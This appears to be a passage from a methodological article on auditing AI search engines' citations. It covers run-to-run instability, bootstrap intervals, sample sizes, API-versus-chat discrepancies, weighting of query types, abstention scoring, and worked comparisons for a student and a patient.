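Even a perfect judge would be grading answers that change from one run to the next. In February and March 2026, Sielinski repeatedly sent Perplexity, Gemini and OpenAI's SearchGPT 200 queries on each of three subjects (bird feeders, multivitamins and running gear). Between two daily runs of the same query, the share of all cited websites that appeared in both answers was typically about 30% for Gemini, 33–40% for SearchGPT and 50% for Perplexity. Sielinski also compared saved copies of the cited pages and found that most had not changed between days, so changing pages can't explain the variation.

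The bootstrap was used to measure the uncertainty in each website's share of citations. If there are 200 saved answers, a program draws 200 at random from them, putting each one back before drawing the next, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It recalculates the share, repeats the process 1,000 times, and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

On running gear, Tom's Guide had about 9.5% of SearchGPT's citations (interval 5.5–12.5%) and Runner's World had 6.0% (4.0–8.0%). Because the intervals overlap, Sielinski concludes that the difference could be noise. Overlap isn't a proper test, because two intervals can overlap even when the difference is statistically significant. An interval for the difference itself would be a better test. I estimate roughly from the published intervals that chance would produce a gap this large about one time in ten, so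 his conclusion holds here.

Tom's Guide's lead was probably real, though one sample was too small to establish it. When Sielinski repeated the running queries every ten minutes for about four hours, Tom's Guide was SearchGPT's most-cited site, with a share between 9.4% and 12.5%.

A single day's sample can also overstate a source's share of citations. *National Geographic* had 3.2% of Gemini's citations on bird feeders on the first day, with a bootstrap interval of 2.4–4.2%, but its average over nine days was 0.5%. The bootstrap resamples answers from one day, so its interval doesn't include variation between days.

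Whole rankings were unstable too. Sielinski compared the order of frequently cited websites on consecutive days, 72 times across the engines and subjects. The data were too imprecise to judge 26 of these comparisons. Only 14 of the other 46 counted as stable, and 13 of those came from Gemini. The count of 14 may be slightly too low, because SearchGPT's five usable comparisons on bird feeders have an average correlation of 0.905, above the stated threshold of 0.9, yet none counts as stable. These are rankings of websites within an engine. A ranking of engines by support averages over many websites and may well be steadier, but it needs intervals for the same reason.

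### How many queries are enough

For a result that is either yes or no for each query, such as whether an answer is one-sided, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the measured share and *n* is the number of queries. *SourceBench* has 20 queries of each type, and the larger sets in the Stanford audit have 150. The margins, in percentage points, are:

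| | 20 queries per type | 150 queries per type |
|---|---|---|
| One type, share near 50% | ±22 | ±8 |
| One type, share near 80% | ±18 | ±6 |
| Difference between two types, both near 50% | ±31 | ±11 |

With 20 queries per type, scores of 60% on explanations and 40% on debates could occur even if there were no real difference between the types. Average citation recall is usually more precise, because most answers score between 0% and 100% rather than at either extreme. If recall varied from answer to answer with a standard deviation of 30 points, the 95% margin of error for one type would be about 13 points with 20 queries and 5 points with about 140.

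Statements in the same answer tend to succeed or fail together because they draw on the same pages, so using the number of statements instead of queries as the sample size makes the scores look more precise than they are. With 150 answers of 13 statements each, treating all 1,950 statements as independent gives a margin of error of about 2 points. If the correlation between statements in an answer is 0.2, the real margin is about 4 points. A bootstrap accounts for this correlation if it resamples whole answers.

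Comparisons between engines can be more precise than comparisons between query types. Two engines can answer the same questions, so a hard question lowers both scores and much of its effect cancels out in the difference. Query types such as explanations and debates contain different questions, so the effect of a hard question doesn't cancel out this way.

Asking more questions also makes an average more precise than repeating the same ones does. Suppose recall has a standard deviation of 30 points between questions and 20 points between runs of the same question. With 400 answers, the average has a margin of error of about 13 points if they come from 20 questions asked 20 times each, and about 3.5 points if they come from 400 questions asked once. Repetition is still the only way to measure how stable an engine's answer to a particular question is.

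### The same company, different citations

Many audits send their questions through an API, the interface for software developers, because it is easier to automate than a chat window. Jiang and colleagues tested whether OpenAI's API gives the same citations as ChatGPT. They put 80 questions to each, 20 times over, and collected both sets of answers to each question within the same three days. The table pools the 20 runs for each question:

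| Share found (%) | GPT-5.3 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pages cited by ChatGPT that the API also cited | 12.3 | 13.0 |
| Pages cited by ChatGPT that the API cited or retrieved | 22.9 | 22.5 |
| Pages cited by the API that ChatGPT also cited | 16.4 | 23.3 |
| Websites cited by ChatGPT that the API also cited | 23.3 | 23.9 |

Some of this mismatch is due to chance. On average, two ChatGPT runs of the same question overlapped by only about 30% in the pages they considered, so even a perfect substitute would miss many pages. Jiang and colleagues didn't compare half of the ChatGPT runs with the other half, which would have shown how much overlap to expect. They also counted supporting pages grouped under a selected reference as cited, even if ChatGPT didn't display them separately, which could lower the match further.

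Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026), in *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, found even less overlap for GPT-5.3 Instant. They compared the API with the ChatGPT website, used without logging in, and ran each prompt three times. Of the pages cited by either route, 4% were cited by both. The overlap was 7% when they counted whole sites instead of individual pages. On the same measure, Jiang and colleagues' results correspond to roughly 8–9% of pages. The prompts may explain some of the difference, because Encarnación and colleagues used multiple-choice questions about social bias and safety, which few people would type into a search engine.

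No simple adjustment would make API results match the website's, because the difference between them changes direction with the kind of question. ChatGPT's website cited a source more often than the API on the bias questions (46.8% of answers against 32.2%) but less often on the safety questions (60.6% against 73.9%).

The gap was even larger for questions about mental health. In *Sources of Truth* (2026), ChatGPT gave an average of 22.0 citations per answer, while GPT-5.4 mini, used through the API, gave 3.8. The API model searched in only half of its requests, but this explains only part of the gap, because its answers that used search still averaged fewer than eight citations. ChatGPT may also have been running a different model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the API.

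Logging in could also matter, because an account brings settings and personal history. Jiang and colleagues used logged-in sessions and Encarnación and colleagues did not, but the two studies differ too much for us to isolate the effect by comparing them. Encarnación and colleagues mention an earlier comparison of API answers with the answers logged-in users received, which found differences in behaviour but covered only 13 prompts. To isolate the effect on citations, researchers would have to send the same questions to the same model at the same time, with and without an account.

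The API and the chat product could cite different pages that support their answers equally well, but neither Jiang and colleagues nor Encarnación and colleagues checked whether they do. Until someone checks, a support rate measured through an API is good evidence about products built on that API and weaker evidence about the chat product.

### Missing pages and replaced systems

Auditors can't check citations to pages that won't open, and roughly 15% of links failed in the DeepTRACE audit. Suppose an engine gives 100 citations, 15 of the pages are unreadable, and 60 of the other 85 support their statements. Excluding the unreadable pages gives a score of 71%, but the true figure could be anything from 60% to 75%.

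Venkit and colleagues defend the exclusion by saying that users probably couldn't open those pages either. This is reasonable for dead links, but a subscriber can read an article behind a paywall. Paywalls are common on news sites and academic journals, so exclusions probably affect news and expert questions more than how-to requests. Xu and Iqbal kept the visible part of 262 paywalled pages, usually the headline and opening paragraphs. A claim could fail because its evidence was behind the paywall, although these pages were under 1% of the total.

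Links can also expire before an evaluator checks them. Some of Gemini's citations link to their sources through a redirect service. These links made up 1.8% of all citations in the data for *What Drives AI Citations?*, and once one had expired, only the website's name remained.

A search engine may change before a study of it is finished or presented. Xu and Iqbal finished collecting AI Overviews in April 2026 and presented the results at a conference in October. Jiang and colleagues planned to test four ChatGPT settings, but OpenAI withdrew two of them before the researchers had finished, leaving results for 32 and 30 questions in those settings, compared with 80 in each of the others. In two of their sessions, ChatGPT also switched to a fallback model without notice, after 14 and 16 successful runs. An auditor who doesn't check which model produced each answer could attribute the scores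 to the wrong one.

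## Combining results from several kinds of query

An engine that does well on factual lookups may do badly on debates, so its overall score depends on how much each kind of question counts. Every overall score contains such weights, even if nobody chose them deliberately. Five methods are available:

| Method | Example | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled average | Overall recall and precision in the Stanford audit | Which types supplied most of the queries and text |
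| Equal weight per type (a macro-average) | Roughly the design of *SourceBench*, with 20 queries of each type | How common each type is in real use |
| Weighted sub-scores | The eight page scores in *SourceBench* | A serious fault that good scores elsewhere outweigh |
| Score card | The eight DeepTRACE metrics | Differences within a grade, and overlap between metrics |
| User votes | Search Arena | Why people voted as they did, and the errors they missed |

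Pooling can give extra weight to long answers as well as to large query sets. Liu and colleagues reported overall recall of 58.7% for Bing Chat and 68.7% for Perplexity. If every query counted equally, their scores for the twelve sets would average about 60.2% and 70.2%. The researchers probably pooled all the statements, so that an answer with ten statements counted ten times as much as an answer with one. Hard questions tend to get longer answers, which would explain why both published figures are lower than the equally weighted ones.

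The overall scores in *SourceBench* aren't unweighted averages of the scores for its five query types either, perhaps because queries with more cited pages count for more. In the published overall scores, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leads the search tool Exa by 81.3 to 80.2. If each query type had equal weight, Exa would lead by 80.0 to 79.7.

A bigger problem is that a false or dangerous page can still get a high weighted score. Under the *SourceBench* rubric, a demonstrably false or dangerous page gets a 1 for factual accuracy. With a 5 for everything else, it would total 87 out of 100, higher than the average page cited by any system except GPT-5. The ranking also depends on the weights. When all eight page scores count equally, Gensee falls from third to fifth, although only 0.007 points on a five-point scale separate third from fifth.

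A score card has no total, so a good result can't cancel a bad one. But the grades are coarse. Venkit and colleagues give two research modes the same "problematic" grade for one-sidedness, although 54.7% of one mode's answers were one-sided and 94.8% of the other's. A reader who counts the good marks is taking an equal-weight average, which partly double-counts metrics that overlap, such as citation accuracy and citation thoroughness.

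Votes give only relative scores, so the best of several poor engines still ranks first. The scores also depend on which questions the voters asked. Miroyan and colleagues found that the advantage of longer answers was less than half as large on factual lookups as on all prompts (coefficients of 0.156 and 0.334). A single length adjustment for all prompts will therefore be too strong for lookups.

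### An order that depends on the weights

The citation F1 scores that Liu and colleagues published in 2023 are now only historical, but they show how easily the ranking of search engines can change when results are combined. Perplexity scored highest on seven of the twelve query sets, Bing Chat on four and NeevaAI on one, but Bing Chat had the highest overall score, 70.9 to Perplexity's 70.6.

Each of those two figures is the harmonic mean of the engine's overall recall and overall precision, not an average of its set scores. Averaging the twelve set scores with equal weights reverses the order, giving Perplexity 72.5 and Bing Chat 72.2.

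The reversal comes from the seven sets of Google queries in the NaturalQuestions collection:

| Average citation F1 | Bing Chat | Perplexity | Bing Chat's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five other sets (essays, debates, two sets of explanations, how-to) | 69.1 | 66.3 | +2.8 |
| Seven Google sets | 74.5 | 77.0 | −2.5 |

If the Google sets together carry a share *w* of the weight, Bing Chat's lead is

$$2.82 - 5.33\,w$$

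Bing Chat and Perplexity tie when the weight on the Google sets, *w*, is about 0.53. The Google sets contain 48.3% of the queries (700 of 1,450) but make up 58.3% of the sets (7 of 12), so Bing Chat leads if each query counts equally and Perplexity leads if each set does.

Other reasonable choices change the order again:

| What counts equally | Bing Chat | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Each query | 71.7 | 71.4 |
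| Each of the twelve sets | 72.2 | 72.5 |
| Each set except WikiHow | 72.8 | 72.2 |
| Five types: essay, debate, explanation, how-to, Google query | 69.8 | 69.0 |
| Four types, with essays and debates combined | 70.0 | 70.2 |

None of this shows which engine was better. If F1 varied between answers with a standard deviation of 30 points, as in the earlier recall example, the margin of error for the difference between two engines over 1,450 queries would be about 2 points. Every gap in the second table is smaller than that. The gaps on particular query types, such as Perplexity's 10.6-point lead on WikiHow queries, are more informative.

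### Near-duplicate query sets

If every query set has equal weight in an average, a type of query counts for more when it is split into more sets. The Stanford researchers divided the Google queries by answer format, which was useful for studying formats but gave those queries seven times the weight of essay questions in any average that weights sets equally.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, propose that similar tasks share their weight. The benchmark's designer decides how far apart any two tasks are, and a formula turns those distances into weights. An eighth Google set would take weight from the other seven and leave the weight of the essay questions almost unchanged. They also prove that no rule can always meet three natural requirements at once: keeping the total weight of a cluster steady, treating symmetrical tasks alike, and giving nearly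 identical tasks nearly identical weights.

Berriaud and Wattenhofer leave the designer to decide how similar two kinds of question are, because the formula can't determine this. That decision can change the ranking. In the Stanford example, merging essays with debates is enough to put Perplexity ahead.

Another approach comes from social choice theory, the study of how to combine votes. Each query set acts as a voter that ranks the engines, so the size of a lead doesn't matter. This keeps a single unusual task from deciding the result. *Vote'n'Rank* (2022) applies this idea to benchmarks, and *Beyond Arrow* (2026) reviews later work of the same kind. *Vote'n'Rank* warns that a system can top an average because of a few outlier tasks, and Perplexity's lead in the average over twelve sets depends on WikiHow.

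However, voting doesn't remove the problem of duplicates. With the twelve sets as voters, Perplexity beats Bing Chat by 7 to 5 and NeevaAI by 9 to 3, so it wins every head-to-head contest. With the five types as voters, Bing Chat beats each of them by 3 to 2.

### Weights from real traffic

One way to avoid arbitrary weights is to weight each type of question by how often people ask it. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) tested five commercial systems on *CRAG*, a benchmark of factual questions from researchers at Meta and two universities. One of the systems was Meta's. People graded each answer as perfect (1 point), acceptable (0.5), missing (0) or incorrect (−1). The researchers then averaged the scores twice, first counting every question equally and then weighting each question type by how often it occurs in real traffic.

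| System (2024) | Right or acceptable (%) | Wrong (%) | No answer (%) | Score, equal weights | Score, traffic weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot Pro | 74.3 | 17.9 | 7.8 | 50.6 | 60.5 |
| Gemini Advanced | 70.9 | 16.6 | 12.5 | 49.3 | 59.3 |
| ChatGPT Plus | 73.1 | 25.0 | 1.9 | 41.5 | 41.8 |
| Meta SG | 62.2 | 16.0 | 21.8 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| Perplexity | 64.6 | 25.3 | 10.1 | 34.9 | 45.9 |

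ChatGPT Plus falls from third place to last. The other four systems gain 9 to 11 points from the traffic weights, presumably because common questions are often simple, but ChatGPT Plus gains almost nothing. The question types may not be the only cause, because the second calculation also gives equal weight to each of five subject areas, such as films and finance, which had different numbers of questions in the first.

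The mix of queries also differs between services. *How2Everything* (2026) cites Chatterji and colleagues (2025), who report that 8.5% of ChatGPT conversations ask for how-to advice. In two public collections of chatbot conversations, the shares are 5.5% and 3.4%. Weights based on one service's traffic may therefore be a poor fit for another's users.

Frequency is also a poor measure of importance. If emergencies make up 1% of someone's health questions, an engine that fails all of them loses at most one point out of 100.

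### Questions without an answer

NeevaAI gave no generated answer to 22.7% of the Stanford queries. Its citation F1 was 69.8 on the queries it answered, about a point below Bing Chat's. Counting each unanswered query as zero reduces the F1 to about 54.0. Lowering only recall, on the grounds that a missing answer contains no bad citations, gives about 60.6.

The score on answered queries is fair when users have another source to turn to if the engine doesn't answer, as NeevaAI's users did with its ordinary search results. But researchers who compare engines this way should use only the queries that all of them answered, so that no engine gains by skipping hard ones.

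The score on all queries, which counts a missing answer as zero, is fair when the user relies on this engine for an answer and would otherwise get nothing, as in a chat window. Even then, zero may be too harsh, because an answer full of unsupported statements also scores about zero and is usually worse than no answer. NeevaAI would match Bing Chat's 70.9 only if each missing answer were worth about 75 points, which seems high for a page of links.

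When a search engine leaves some queries unanswered, the mix of query types among its answers can also change unnoticed. Suppose an audit sent Google 100 explanation requests from Reddit and 100 Amazon shopping keywords, then pooled the overviews. At the rates Grossman and colleagues found, about 85% of those overviews would answer explanation requests. Researchers should therefore report the share of unanswered queries for each type and apply the weights to the query types rather than to the answers returned.

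For factual questions, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that ordinary grading encourages guessing. If a right answer earns 1 point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn 0, a guess can only help. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed grade in this way. They propose telling the system to answer only if it is more than a stated share *t* confident, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for an error. A system with probability *p* of being right then expects

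$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

points from answering. This is positive exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% (the paper prints 2, but its own formula gives 3) and 9 points for 90%.

The *CRAG* results show how much the penalty matters. If only right and acceptable answers count, Meta SG comes last of the five because it so often declined to answer. With the published penalty of 1 point, it almost ties with ChatGPT Plus. With a penalty of 3 points and equal weights, it would beat ChatGPT Plus easily, and Gemini Advanced would overtake Copilot Pro. ChatGPT Plus and Perplexity would both fall below zero, the score of a system that never answers. This recalculation is a little unfair, since the systems had no instructions about such a penalty.

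### Scores that should stay separate

Averaging different properties is riskier than averaging query types. Suppose one engine's sources support 90% of its statements but only 60% are true, and another engine's figures are reversed. Both average 75%. Someone who wants a quick fact and won't open the links should choose the second. A historian collecting what various newspapers claimed about an event might prefer the first, because the newspapers' errors are part of the subject.

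Averaging scores for correctness and support can also make it hard to see how often an answer is both correct and supported. In Oumi's test of AI Overviews, the rates for correct answers (91%) and supported claims (67%) average 79%, but only 39% of the overviews were both correct and fully supported. If a user needs both, researchers should count the answers that meet both conditions.

Source quality and balance raise further problems because source quality describes a page, support describes a statement and its citations, and balance describes a whole answer. Adding them together requires deciding how many points of balance make up for a point of support, and that decision makes sense only for a particular purpose. A debating society might accept weaker sources in return for a wider range of arguments, but a pharmacist checking a dose would not.

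Some metrics don't apply to every type of query. "What is the queen of spain's name" has no opposing sides, so its answer can't be scored for balance. Venkit and colleagues sensibly leave expert questions out of their one-sidedness score, which is 54.7% for GPT-5 Deep Research. If the answers to those questions all counted as balanced, the score would fall to about 30%, and the model's grade on the DeepTRACE score card would improve from problematic to borderline. If they all counted as one-sided because they lacked arguments for and against, the score would rise to about 75%. A metric that doesn't apply to a query should be left blank, and its weight should go to the metrics that do.

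### A procedure for a combined comparison

These problems suggest an order of work:

1. Define the use and its query mix before looking at any scores. This includes deciding what a missing answer costs the user.
2. Report each type separately, with an interval and the share of unanswered queries. Leave out metrics that don't apply.
3. Set minimum standards for serious errors. An engine that fails one is out, however good its other results are.
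4. Calculate a weighted total for the remaining engines, then repeat it with other plausible weights. If the order changes, report a tie or say which users should prefer which engine.

The third step comes before the total because a total lets strengths make up for dangerous weaknesses. DRACO gives negative points for dangerous medical advice, but this is only a partial alternative. A task's score can't fall below zero, so a system can lose no more than its credit for that task by producing a dangerous report.

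#### A student

Suppose a student in 2023 wanted help with essays and was choosing between Bing Chat and Perplexity. The student expected 40% of the questions to be requests for explanations, 30% factual lookups, 20% essay or debate questions and 10% how-to requests. The margins below again assume a standard deviation of 30 points.

| Type | Share of use | Bing Chat F1 | Perplexity F1 | Margin for each score |
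|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation | 40% | 71.1 | 63.4 | ±3 |
| Factual lookup (Google queries) | 30% | 74.5 | 77.0 | ±2 |
| Essay or debate | 20% | 69.0 | 64.3 | ±3 |
| How-to | 10% | 65.4 | 76.0 | ±5 |
| Weighted total | 100% | 71.1 | 68.9 | |

For a student whose teacher will check the references, a citation that doesn't support its sentence is a serious error. If the student requires at least 80% citation precision on essay and debate questions, that requirement decides the choice between Bing Chat and Perplexity before any scores are combined. Bing Chat had 88.8% precision on both sets, while Perplexity had 61.7% on essays and 68.4% on debates. The student should still look at the usefulness ratings, because Bing Chat's answers to essay questions were among its least useful.

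With a minimum of 60%, both engines pass, so the comparison depends on their totals. Bing Chat's lead of 2.2 points is about as large as its margin of error, so it is weak evidence that Bing Chat is better. The lead also depends on the mix of questions the student asks, and would disappear if how-to requests made up 22% of them and explanations 28%.

A more typical user might have chosen differently. In the ChatGPT figures that *How2Everything* cites, requests for specific information make up 18.3% of conversations, tutoring or teaching 10.2% and how-to advice 8.5%. If we match these roughly to the Google, Reddit and WikiHow sets and ignore all other uses, Perplexity scores 73.0 and Bing Chat 71.4. Perplexity benefits because this mix has no essay questions and more than twice the student's share of how-to requests.

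#### A patient

Patients need a different comparison of search engines. The Stanford audit had no medical set, and even high citation recall wouldn't make medical advice safe. The mix of queries might include questions about symptoms, medicines and test results. Emergencies are rare and would count for little in a weighted average, so an engine should have to meet a separate minimum standard on them.

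A patient might require that an engine direct people to appropriate care in at least 99% of emergencies. In the medical study by Agnoli and colleagues, about 21 of 413 AI Overviews on emergency-referral questions failed to do so. This failure rate of 5%, with an interval from roughly 3% to 8%, would not meet the patient's standard. To show with 95% confidence that an engine meets it, researchers would need about 300 emergency questions with no failures. A set of 20 questions could reveal a very bad engine, but it is too small to show that an engine meets the standard.

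Missing answers need two scoring rules. For a question about combining medicines, declining to answer and suggesting a pharmacist may be the best response, and deducting 9 points for an error would reflect that. But if someone may be having a heart attack, a blank response is itself a serious failure.

Among engines that pass, correctness and completeness should carry more weight than support, because a patient may act on the answer without opening a link. Source quality matters more to patients who read the cited pages. Balance applies to questions on which doctors disagree about a treatment, but not to settled ones such as whether antibiotics work against viruses. The patient can then vary the weights for completeness and support. If one engine stays ahead throughout, it is a fairly safe choice. If the engines' ranking changes, the patient is better off comparing results for the questions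 they expect to ask.
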